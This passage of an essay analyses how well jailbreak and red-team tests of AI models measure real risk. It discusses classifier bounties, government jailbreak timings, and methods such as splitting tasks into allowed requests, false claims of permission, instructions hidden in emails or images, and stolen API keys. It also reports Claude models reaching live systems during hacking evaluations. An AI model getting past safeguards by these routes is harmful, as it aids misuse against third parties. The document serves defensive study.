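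A's user also gets about 90 wrong answers and may not be able to tell which they are. A novice who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but one who trusts a confident mistake can waste weeks of work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often know too little to recognise a wrong answer, and their participants had not even used jailbreaks.

This is a good reason to distrust high success rates, but not to dismiss jailbreaks. Some barely reduced accuracy, and a sensible attacker would look for one of those. Nikolić and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier research. Jailbreaks made answers worse on one benchmark but caused little loss on another, which tested only one jailbreak. Their own experiments used models that are now old and didn't test the plain claims of permission that criminals in the Talos logs used. Such a lie leaves the technical request unchanged, so it may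 reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all.

### Information that is already public

Sceptics also argue that a jailbreak matters little if the model only repeats what is in a library or on a website, because the attacker saves only a little time. This is a strong objection to tests that use the stock question about how to build a bomb, where the uplift may be close to zero.

The objection is weaker when the attacker needs more than one fact. Information can be public but scattered over dozens of papers that contradict each other or leave out steps. The attacker has to find the relevant parts, fit them together and work out why an attempt failed. A search engine can find a page about a common mistake, but it can't find that mistake in a novice's notes. Gupta and colleagues define the danger as a reduction in the time, skill or judgment needed to turn dispersed information into a plan.

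The computer-based study supports this reply. Its internet group could search the public web but got only about 5% of the questions right, so public information was evidently not enough for most of them. The laboratory trial is more favourable to the sceptics, since people with the internet completed the central tasks about as often as people with AI. Both results can be true because the trial's tasks also required physical skill. Hacking doesn't, so the laboratory result is weak evidence of how much AI helps a novice hacker.

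Open-weight models are now also part of what is "already public". Hong and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both compared AI with a search engine, which is the right way to measure what AI adds. But an attacker refused by a closed model can download an open one, so these studies may overstate what that closed model adds. As open models improve, attackers become more capable, but the uplift from any single closed model shrinks.

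Most of this evidence concerns novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on participants' performance in growing cells, but nearly all their participants had very little experience.

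The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, so a trial on novices can't show how much Claude helped them. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, but expects these to be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before.

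## Where jailbreak testing is the right test

A closed model's resistance to jailbreaks matters little if an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model or a search engine, but much more if only closed models have the dangerous ability. In that case, anyone without a copy of the parameters has to get past the company's safeguards, so the chance of a successful attack can't be higher than the chance of getting past them. For example, if 5% of those who try get past the safeguards, and a fifth of these can carry out the rest of the attack, 1% succeed. More skill or better equipment for the rest of the attack could raise that to 5% at most.

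This limit holds only if the test covers every way past the safeguards. A team that tries engineered prompts but never splits a job into harmless parts, or never uses a key stolen from a customer who has special permission, will set the limit too low.

Anthropic's best models come close to this situation. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is for the public and has extra safeguards in biology and hacking, while Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of both reports that, with the safeguards switched off, Mythos turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, though the test left out the browser's other defences. The weaker Claude Opus 5 succeeded 131 times. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking, most interfaces pass it to the older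 Opus 4.8, so Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. A jailbreak of Fable would therefore give an attacker hacking ability that Opus 4.8 lacks. Version 5.2, released in November 2026, has the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Universal jailbreaks and the 2025 bounty

A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of requests in one field, such as chemical weapons, and produces detailed answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic concentrates on these because a novice trying to make a weapon would have many questions, would need detailed and correct answers to nearly all of them, and couldn't recognise a wrong one. A trick that works on one question in ten would leave that person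 stuck. It might be enough for an expert who lacks a single fact, so testing for universal jailbreaks is less informative about the risk from experts.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A model without safeguards generated examples of both, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

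Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got more than six answers with about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, and nobody got all ten with even half that detail.

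One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed because of an engineering error that let testers receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Only a test of the complete system could have exposed the error.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. The researchers then built a more practical version, which refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. Bounty participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this version with few added refusals.

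Anthropic also ran an eight-level challenge in February 2025 that was open to the public. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### The later version

In the original design, one classifier checked only the prompt and the other checked only the answer, so attackers disguised each half to look harmless by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the prompt. They then tried a system that used less computation, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Paid testers attacked all three systems with eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

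| System | Requests sent | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | none with full detail |

The exchange classifier had about half as many high-risk jailbreaks per request as the separate classifiers, but this comparison is based on only 15 jailbreaks. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time by chance. The zero for two-stage screening also depends on who took part, because experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

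The final version adds a check that uses very little compute and reads the main model's internal activity while it writes. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on this version, and none found a jailbreak that got all eight answers in full detail. If these testers needed 570 hours on average to find one, 1,700 hours would produce none about 5% of the time. The result is good evidence that such testers need more than 570 hours on average, but it doesn't show how long the outside experts would need.

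The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million, compared with 3,800 extra refusals at the earlier rate of 0.38%. It also costs less than a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. That classifier cost about 50% more than the original pair, so the overhead should now be around 1%. This removes much of the commercial argument against using classifiers.

Getting past the original pair could also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right. Under two of the attacks, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%, a jailbreak tax of 56% and 34% by Nikolić and colleagues' formula. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because attackers could probably find a method that reduces accuracy less.

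### How long government experts need

Companies that publish such results are testing their own products, so outside figures are useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time its testers needed to find universal jailbreaks rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's Xander Davies said it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

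The time also depended on the subject. Testers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Davies concludes that the improvement comes from the work companies put into safeguards. That would explain why the hardest jailbreaks are in biology, where companies have worked most on safeguards.

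A criminal group could easily afford to pay someone for seven hours of work. But AISI's testers have broken many models before, and a newcomer would presumably take much longer. The testers' times also aren't directly comparable with the 27 and 100 hours in Anthropic's bounty, because different people attacked different systems.

### Tests of the current models

Anthropic hired outside testers to see whether Fable 5.1 would help with hacking. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan asked 200 questions, half of which were harmful and half of which had both good and bad uses. It got useful answers to two questions, both of the kind with good and bad uses.

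Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws. The testers found no universal jailbreak, and Fable alone never produced a complete attack. In ten sessions, however, they split the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how that type of flaw works. Four of these sessions ended in a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the crucial parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models would have done about as well without Fable. Giving the weaker model the same four tasks and the same amount of human help would test this.

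The classifiers matter more because Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it can't check. The criminals in the Talos logs relied on such claims. Testers could find this weakness by testing the model without its classifiers, and could test Fable as sold to see whether the classifiers make up for it.

The system card describes jailbreaking these safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It reports no jailbreak of critical severity, which leaves open the possibility of less serious ones. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, CyberScoop similarly noted that Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak but didn't say whether testers had found partial ones.

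Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentary on system cards, agrees with Anthropic's same judgment about version 5.2 (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But he doubts that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning of a model that could replace those experts. A company that underestimates what its model can do will also underestimate what a jailbreak would let people do with it.

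### The bypass that weaker models could match

An incident in June 2026 shows what can happen when a jailbreak report lacks a comparison with other models. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

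Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model the company tried could write the code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If these results are right, the jailbreak was real but gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach this conclusion, but other researchers could repeat the comparison fairly easily. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

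Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Such a jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but would now score zero because every scanner detects it.

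For companies that use it, the scale addresses much of the criticism that jailbreak tests ignore uplift. It also helps with public jailbreak claims that are hard to assess. Days after Fable 5's release, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable had not produced some of the published answers and that the others contained only general information from public sources.

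### What prize contests pay for

Contests pay people to look for weaknesses in AI systems before criminals find them. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its public Arena with a competition for $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants try to hijack AI agents by prompt injection, for example by planting text in web pages or forum posts. This closely matches the real attack, because the agent works for somebody else and the planted text may be the attacker's only contact with it.

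The prizes also influence what people look for. Contestants earn money for breaking a model within the rules, so they have no reason to check whether a stolen key or a weaker model would do the same job. Someone who expects criminals to pay more for a jailbreak may not submit it. The pay is also uncertain. A $15,000 prize for 100 hours of work comes to $150 an hour, but someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning would earn $15 an hour on average.

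When the Arena opened in 2024, people could jailbreak some Chinese open models within minutes, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually within about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Testing agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If contestants find nothing, the safeguards may be strong or the best attackers may have stayed away. Sponsors can fix the weaknesses that contestants find and advertise the models that nobody broke.

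Gray Swan requires a person to direct every AI agent that a contestant uses. That rule is sensible, but criminals don't have to follow it. Companies can partly make up for this with their own automated attackers. Anthropic's attacker can call the model up to 400 times per task, gets a signal when the classifiers have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did.

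### Planning for the worst attacker

Most criminals won't spend 100 hours on a jailbreak, but whether testers should depends on how much harm one attacker can do. Suppose 10,000 people use a model for fraud and each steals $1,000, for a total of $10 million. A safeguard that stops all but the ten most skilled cuts the loss to $10,000, which is an excellent result. If each of those ten could start an epidemic, the same safeguard would be far from adequate. Developers should therefore test fraud safeguards against typical criminals' methods and biological weapons safeguards against the best attackers they can hire.

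Assumptions about the attacker also change the measured success rate. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, a 2024 workshop talk, compared popular automated attacks while limiting how far a prompt could depart from ordinary text and how much computing power an attack could use. Even the best attacks, adapted to these limits, had difficulty exceeding a 40% success rate. The researchers concluded that models were less vulnerable in realistic chats than people had believed. That is reassuring about attackers who must stay within the limits, but a wealthy one could buy more computing power.

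The usual objection to jailbreak testing is that the most dangerous attackers also have the best alternatives. A government could employ its own experts, bribe an employee or steal the model's parameters, so an elaborate jailbreak test may imitate someone who would never need a jailbreak. This is a good reason to test those other paths too, but a less convincing reason to neglect jailbreaks when a model can do something that no alternative can. GTG-50020, for example, wasn't satisfied with free access to other models.

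### When an expert's jailbreak spreads

One person can develop a jailbreak that many others use, as with an altered open model. If someone spends 100 hours on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, that is six minutes of work per user. Trim tried to profit from this with a guide to jailbreaking Claude, and criminals were still passing around prompts from 2023. Tests by experts can therefore show what ordinary criminals will be able to do later.

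But a developer can read the same forums, and a prompt that many people use is easier for a monitor to recognise. Within 18 days of the export controls, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Shared jailbreaks are therefore most dangerous before the developer learns of them. A seller like Trim can delay that discovery by keeping the jailbreak inside a product.

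### Simple methods and missing cases

Criminals may also use simple methods only because these still work. If so, engineered jailbreaks should become more common as models get harder to deceive. Alternatively, attackers may give up and go elsewhere, as the Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos logs did. Anthropic's September 2026 report fits the second prediction better. Its cases covered hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns, weapons and biology, and Anthropic says none involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, apart from one distillation case. That case appears to be Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up on Fable.

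The safeguards may explain this, but there are other possible explanations. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable came out on 9 June. Because of the suspension, the public could use it on only about 65 of those 274 days. Anthropic also planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable after 7 July and restricted Mythos to approved organisations. Criminals who already had a working system built on Opus also had little reason to switch.

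The report also covers only notable cases that Anthropic noticed. Suppose it contained 30 cases and that, without any special safeguards, each would have had a 5% chance of involving Fable. The chance that none of them involved Fable would then be about 21% (0.95³⁰).

Anthropic could test the explanation with its own records. It could count how many accounts kept trying, moved to an older Claude model or stopped after Fable's safeguards blocked an attempt at misuse. Zhipu's switch and the virus researcher who stayed on weaker models suggest that the safeguards drive some people away, but two cases can't show how often that happens.

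### What attackers lose by switching

Blocking attackers from one model can leave them worse off even if they switch to another, but how much worse depends on the task. If an attacker gives up on Fable 5.1 and gets past all of Opus 5's safeguards instead, the chance of building a working attack on the Firefox test falls from 98% to 52%. But in a separate test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so an attacker who only wanted to find flaws would be no worse off. These results support Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code while blocking it from writing attacks.

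The loss also shrinks as open models catch up with closed ones, so each jailbreak test of a closed model has to include a new comparison with the best open model.

Closing the path also hinders honest users. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them releases nothing dangerous. The classifier that stopped Amazon's technique also interrupted ordinary programming more often. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The model still refuses work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

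## Tests that follow the whole attack path

Classifiers screen what people send to a model, but someone who wants an AI company's secrets can try its office software instead. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' sales, HR and IT software, not through Claude. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

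Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said customers' conversations, source code and model weights were never exposed. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

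If that is right, Cathedral switched to an easier path after a harder one failed, and the 12 hours exclude the days it spent on the harder one. Even a thorough jailbreak test of Claude would not have found the easier path. But Cathedral's goal was easier than a thief's might be. People familiar with the test said it wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Almost any sensitive record would serve that goal. Someone who wanted Claude's weights would have had to get further, and nobody has shown that this path leads to them.

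Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the rules for outside researchers and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the Post. He thought Cathedral had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though many companies have the same difficulty. A shared record of what the agents did and when the monitoring detected them would have settled part of this dispute.

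### Working backwards from the harm

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Its paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends starting with the harm a product could cause and working back to how an attacker could cause it. For an assistant that summarises email, one possible harm is that the user clicks on a malicious link. A scammer could cause this by sending an email with hidden instructions for the assistant, so the red team would try that.

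This approach also finds attacks that don't involve the model. In one video-processing product, Microsoft's team found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. A team that started with a list of jailbreaks would probably have missed it.

Microsoft's team prefers simple attacks because real attackers are more likely to use them. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the request came as text, but often complied when the instructions appeared in a picture. The team also matches its attacks to the model's abilities. A small model may be unable to read a request in an elaborate encoding, so testing it that way wastes time.

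The stated aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, which in the weakest-link model means a negative net return for the path. A company can tell whether it has achieved this only if its red team records how much time and money each attack took.

Security consultants describe similar priorities. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, says that most of the problems in companies' AI systems are old mistakes, such as giving a program more access than it needs. In the Salesloft Drift chatbot incident, intruders stole credentials and used them to reach other systems and sensitive data. Van Tuyl works for SpecterOps, which sells this kind of test. Most of the organisations in the article build products around someone else's model, so the article is weak evidence about how people misuse the models themselves.

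### Profiles of likely attackers

A red team that works back from a harm still has to determine who would try to cause it. Sinha and colleagues, who compared AI and cyber red-teaming, want AI red teams to profile likely attackers, as cyber red teams do. Each profile covers an attacker's goals, resources and methods. The team builds it from threat intelligence and the tested system's own records, and updates it often. The team then concentrates on weaknesses that would do a lot of damage and that these attackers would probably exploit.

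A red team could already build several attacker profiles from the cases in Anthropic's reports and the Talos logs. One could describe a lone hacktivist who has no account and collects stolen keys. A team imitating that person would measure how long the company took to notice a misused key. Another could describe an ordinary customer who lies about having permission. The team would then start with a valid account and measure how much the lie let it do. A company could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

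In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI argue that red teams should test the whole system, meaning the product together with its users, the staff who run it and the monitors that watch it. They argue that a single harmful answer is a disaster only in a few fields, such as biological weapons. Most misuse takes many requests, so a company can also limit the damage by catching the user partway through.

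Suppose a fraudster needs 1,000 messages from a model that never refuses, and the company bans each account after 50. The attack success rate is 100%, but the first account produces only 5% of the messages, so the fraudster needs 19 more accounts. Whether the bans work depends on how cheaply the fraudster can get those accounts, which a red team can find out by trying to get them.

Under this proposal, a red team would try to complete a harmful task without triggering the monitor. Researchers would assume that a company can ban people who send too many suspicious requests to a closed model, and that attackers can fine-tune an open model. Companies would also prepare to detect new jailbreaks and block them quickly.

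Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both separately and together. If a model's own refusals stop 90% of harmful requests and a classifier also stops 90%, only 1% get through both if their mistakes are unrelated. If both miss the same requests, 10% get through, as many as with one safeguard alone.

They also warn against trusting scores. A tester who finds one jailbreak that works and stops there reports a 100% success rate. If the same tester also tries 99 that fail, the rate drops to 1%, although the model is no safer. Profiles and whole-system tests don't remove this problem, so a red team still has to describe what it tried.

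### Scoring the request and the answer

Success rates also treat all forbidden answers alike, a weakness that Scale AI's more recent method addresses. Oathout and colleagues described the method in November 2026, in the same article as their comparison of open and closed models. Graders first judge how harmful the request is, before seeing the answer, because a harmless answer would make the request look innocent and a dangerous one would make it look malicious.

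They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm by asking what the user would still have to supply. Someone with an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone with working code only has to point it at a target. They use the two scores to give each finding one of three grades, from medium to critical. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked for it to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

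Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool. They ignore cover stories, including claims to be a professional tester, and score what the user asked for. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Oathout and colleagues want experts to judge whether any code the model writes as an agent is dangerous.

This is clearly better than counting forbidden answers, and it suits attacks in which criminals lie to the model or split up a task. Oathout and colleagues call the second score "capability uplift", but it doesn't compare the answer with what the user could get elsewhere. A scanner that anyone can download therefore scores the same as one that no other model could write. Anthropic's proposed severity scale would fill this gap by comparing a jailbreak with existing tools.

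A model trained to do well on this test by ignoring cover stories may also refuse honest testers who name a client's network. The company would still need an outside check of who owns the target.

### How European banks test themselves

Some European banks already have to undergo tests that combine several of these ideas. In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a framework for threat intelligence-based ethical red-teaming that it developed with the EU's national central banks. Since January 2025 an EU regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has required such tests for the financial companies that supervisors select. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that these companies must take a test at least every three years, and that the ECB is responsible for the tests of the most significant banks. In its guide for those banks, the ECB (2025) notes that only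 DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, not TIBER-EU.

The detailed rules, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, call for a test that "mimics the tactics, techniques and procedures of real-life threat actors". The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) divides the work into preparation, testing and closure. During preparation, a few people at the bank plan the test and agree with the authorities on which critical functions it will cover.

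An intelligence provider then studies the bank, works out who is likely to attack it and how, and writes several scenarios. It hands these to a separate red team, which turns them into attack plans and carries them out on the systems the bank uses every day. Qualysec, a security company, says the bank's defenders don't know a test is under way. Guards at American nuclear plants, by contrast, know the date of the mock assault.

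The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. It then has four weeks to write its report. Within ten weeks, the attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the defenders write their own report. The bank gives its supervisor the main findings and a plan for fixing the problems.

### What would work for AI companies

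An AI company could test its own service in much the same way. Suppose an intelligence provider proposes that the red team imitate a small espionage group that uses stolen API keys. A few customers agree to let the team take their keys, and the team uses the company's model to attack a network it built for the test. The employees who investigate misuse are not told. The company learns how far the team got before anyone noticed, how long the keys kept working, and how quickly the team regained access after a ban. A regulator sees the results and checks the fixes.

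Such a test would provide most of the numbers that a jailbreak test leaves out. AI companies also have much of the threat intelligence needed for it, because they keep records of the accounts they ban.

Other parts of the banks' method would be harder to copy. Someone who attacks a bank usually wants the bank's own money or data, so the bank's systems are a realistic target. But misuse of a model usually harms a third party, so the red team has to build a stand-in for the victim. A simulated company network will probably be easier to attack than a real one, with fewer staff watching it. The team can't follow the path to a biological weapon to its end and has to use harmless tasks instead, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial.

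An open-weight model that people can run on their own machines also has no live service to test, but its developer can still have a team alter it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A three-year cycle would be far too slow for AI models. Fable 5.2 came out about five months after Fable 5, and a 12-week attack would have taken more than half of that time. But a company probably changes its account checks, monitoring and procedures less often than its models. It could test those safeguards with a long exercise every year or so, and give each new model a shorter test of its refusals and classifiers.

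### From testing hours to expected harm

A realistic test measures how many hours attacks take and how often they succeed, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much harm may follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use test results to estimate that harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, the developer argues that with its safeguards in place, the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant stays below a set threshold.

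Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get them answered, and the developer plots a curve for each red-teamer showing the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer adjusts the curves for safeguards it has tested separately, such as account bans, and extends them into a smooth trend to estimate how much the safeguards would delay an attacker. It then uses this estimate to model how many attackers the delay would discourage and how much harm the rest would do.

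A simplified version of the calculation looks like this:

added harm = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

In an invented example, 1,000 people a year attempt an attack. Each has a 1% chance of success with the model's help and a 0.2% chance without it. If the model had no safeguards and everyone used it, it would add 1,000 × 0.008 = 8 successful attacks a year. Suppose the red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes 40 hours, and that 5% of attackers would persist that long. The model then adds 0.4 successful attacks a year, or two every five years.

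If 20% of attackers would persist for 40 hours, the model adds 1.6 attacks a year. The red team's result is the same in both cases, but the estimated harm is four times as high.

Of the inputs in this example, the red team measured only the 40 hours, and even that depends on judgement. The testers may be more skilled than most attackers, the experts may have chosen the wrong requests, and part of the curve may cover hours that nobody tested. The other inputs are mostly guesses:

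- A company can count the people it bans, but not those it fails to notice or those who would start if a model became more useful.
- Nobody knows how long real attackers would keep trying, because the ones who give up may have moved to another model.
- Trials can give a rough idea of how much a model raises the chance of success, but only for harmless tasks and for the kinds of people who took part.
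- The harm from a successful attack has to come from past cases or expert opinion, and for the worst attacks there are few past cases.

Errors in these inputs multiply. If the estimates of how many people try, the share who get past the safeguards, the difference this makes to their chance of success, and the harm per success are each too low by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 3⁴ = 81. A developer should therefore give a range and be very cautious about claiming that the harm is just below the threshold.

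The calculation is still useful because a developer that releases a model has already made these guesses, at least implicitly. Writing them down lets an outsider dispute the 5% without rejecting the whole argument. It also helps when someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the 40 hours to one, because the developer can recalculate the risk using the larger share of attackers who would persist for an hour, then decide how quickly to respond.

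### What the law requires

The main AI laws don't require a test like the banks'. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Both let developers decide how to test their models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists red-teaming as one way to evaluate a model and calls for scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. A developer could satisfy these rules with a test that follows a whole attack path, but neither the Act nor the code requires an outside team to imitate particular attackers on the live service, which DORA requires for banks.

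Older security standards come closer in one respect. Majumdar and colleagues note that NIST Special Publication 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, already includes red-team exercises that simulate attackers. These exercises target an organisation's computer systems, so they would be more likely to find Cathedral's way into Anthropic than to catch a customer who lies to Claude.

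### Cost, law and secrecy

Long tests are expensive, though perhaps less than they sound. Five people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks spend 2,400 hours, less than testers spent on Anthropic's 2025 bounty. A leading AI company can afford that, but a small one may not. DORA deals with this by requiring them only of companies that supervisors select. Companies can also share the work with outsiders. Microsoft, for example, has formed an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts to help test AI systems (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

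The legal risk may be harder to manage. A red team that uses a stolen key without its owner's consent, or breaks into a supplier's software without permission, may be committing a crime. Leading AI companies' usage policies often don't protect researchers who act in good faith, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Bug bounties give outsiders limited permission, and *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes an attack that was part of a bug-hunting programme. But Anthropic and Cathedral still disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules of such a programme. Written permission therefore has to specify which systems the team may enter and what it must report.

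Realistic tests can also harm outsiders. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Claude models got into real computer systems during three hacking evaluations. A misconfigured outside test environment had been left connected to the internet, and the models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards against hacking. A red team that has an agent carry out a whole attack therefore needs someone who can stop the agent and a network the agent can't leave.

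Companies and governments have good reasons to keep threat intelligence secret, since an attacker who reads how a company recognised a banned account can avoid being recognised the same way. Banks can still use the intelligence in tests by sharing it only with the authorities and the people who run the test. But outsiders can't judge whether the testers imitated a serious attacker. A company that pays for its own intelligence may also prefer a provider that names attackers the company can already stop. GAO raised a similar concern when the nuclear industry objected to some of the weapons its plants had to defend against. A supervisor who can see the secret scenarios and reject weak ones would reduce this problem.

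### New attackers and other people's models

A profile can only describe attackers somebody has already noticed. The Talos logs came from careless criminals, and a red team that imitated only them would never try an engineered jailbreak. A team that relied on records from before September 2025 might also have missed the way GTG-1002 automated its attacks. Sinha and colleagues accept that red teams should also explore attacks nobody has seen yet, provided they say clearly what kind of attacker they have in mind. A team could spend most of its time on known attackers and keep the rest for its own ideas. Past cases are probably a good guide for fraud, but red teams testing for biological weapons mostly have to anticipate attackers with no track record.

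A team that follows an attack path to its end will also find weaknesses that the developer can't repair. Cathedral's path ran through other companies' software, and Zhipu replaced Fable with a competitor's model. Warning the other companies helps only if they act. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the weakness after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

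DORA allows several banks that share a supplier to test it together, and AI companies could do the same with their shared vendors. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already tests models from several companies, would be better suited to testing attacks that move between models. It could give one red team a harmful goal and a choice of models, including open-weight ones, and repeat the test with each closed model removed in turn. If the team succeeds just as often without a particular model, stronger refusals on that model would do little to stop this kind of attacker.
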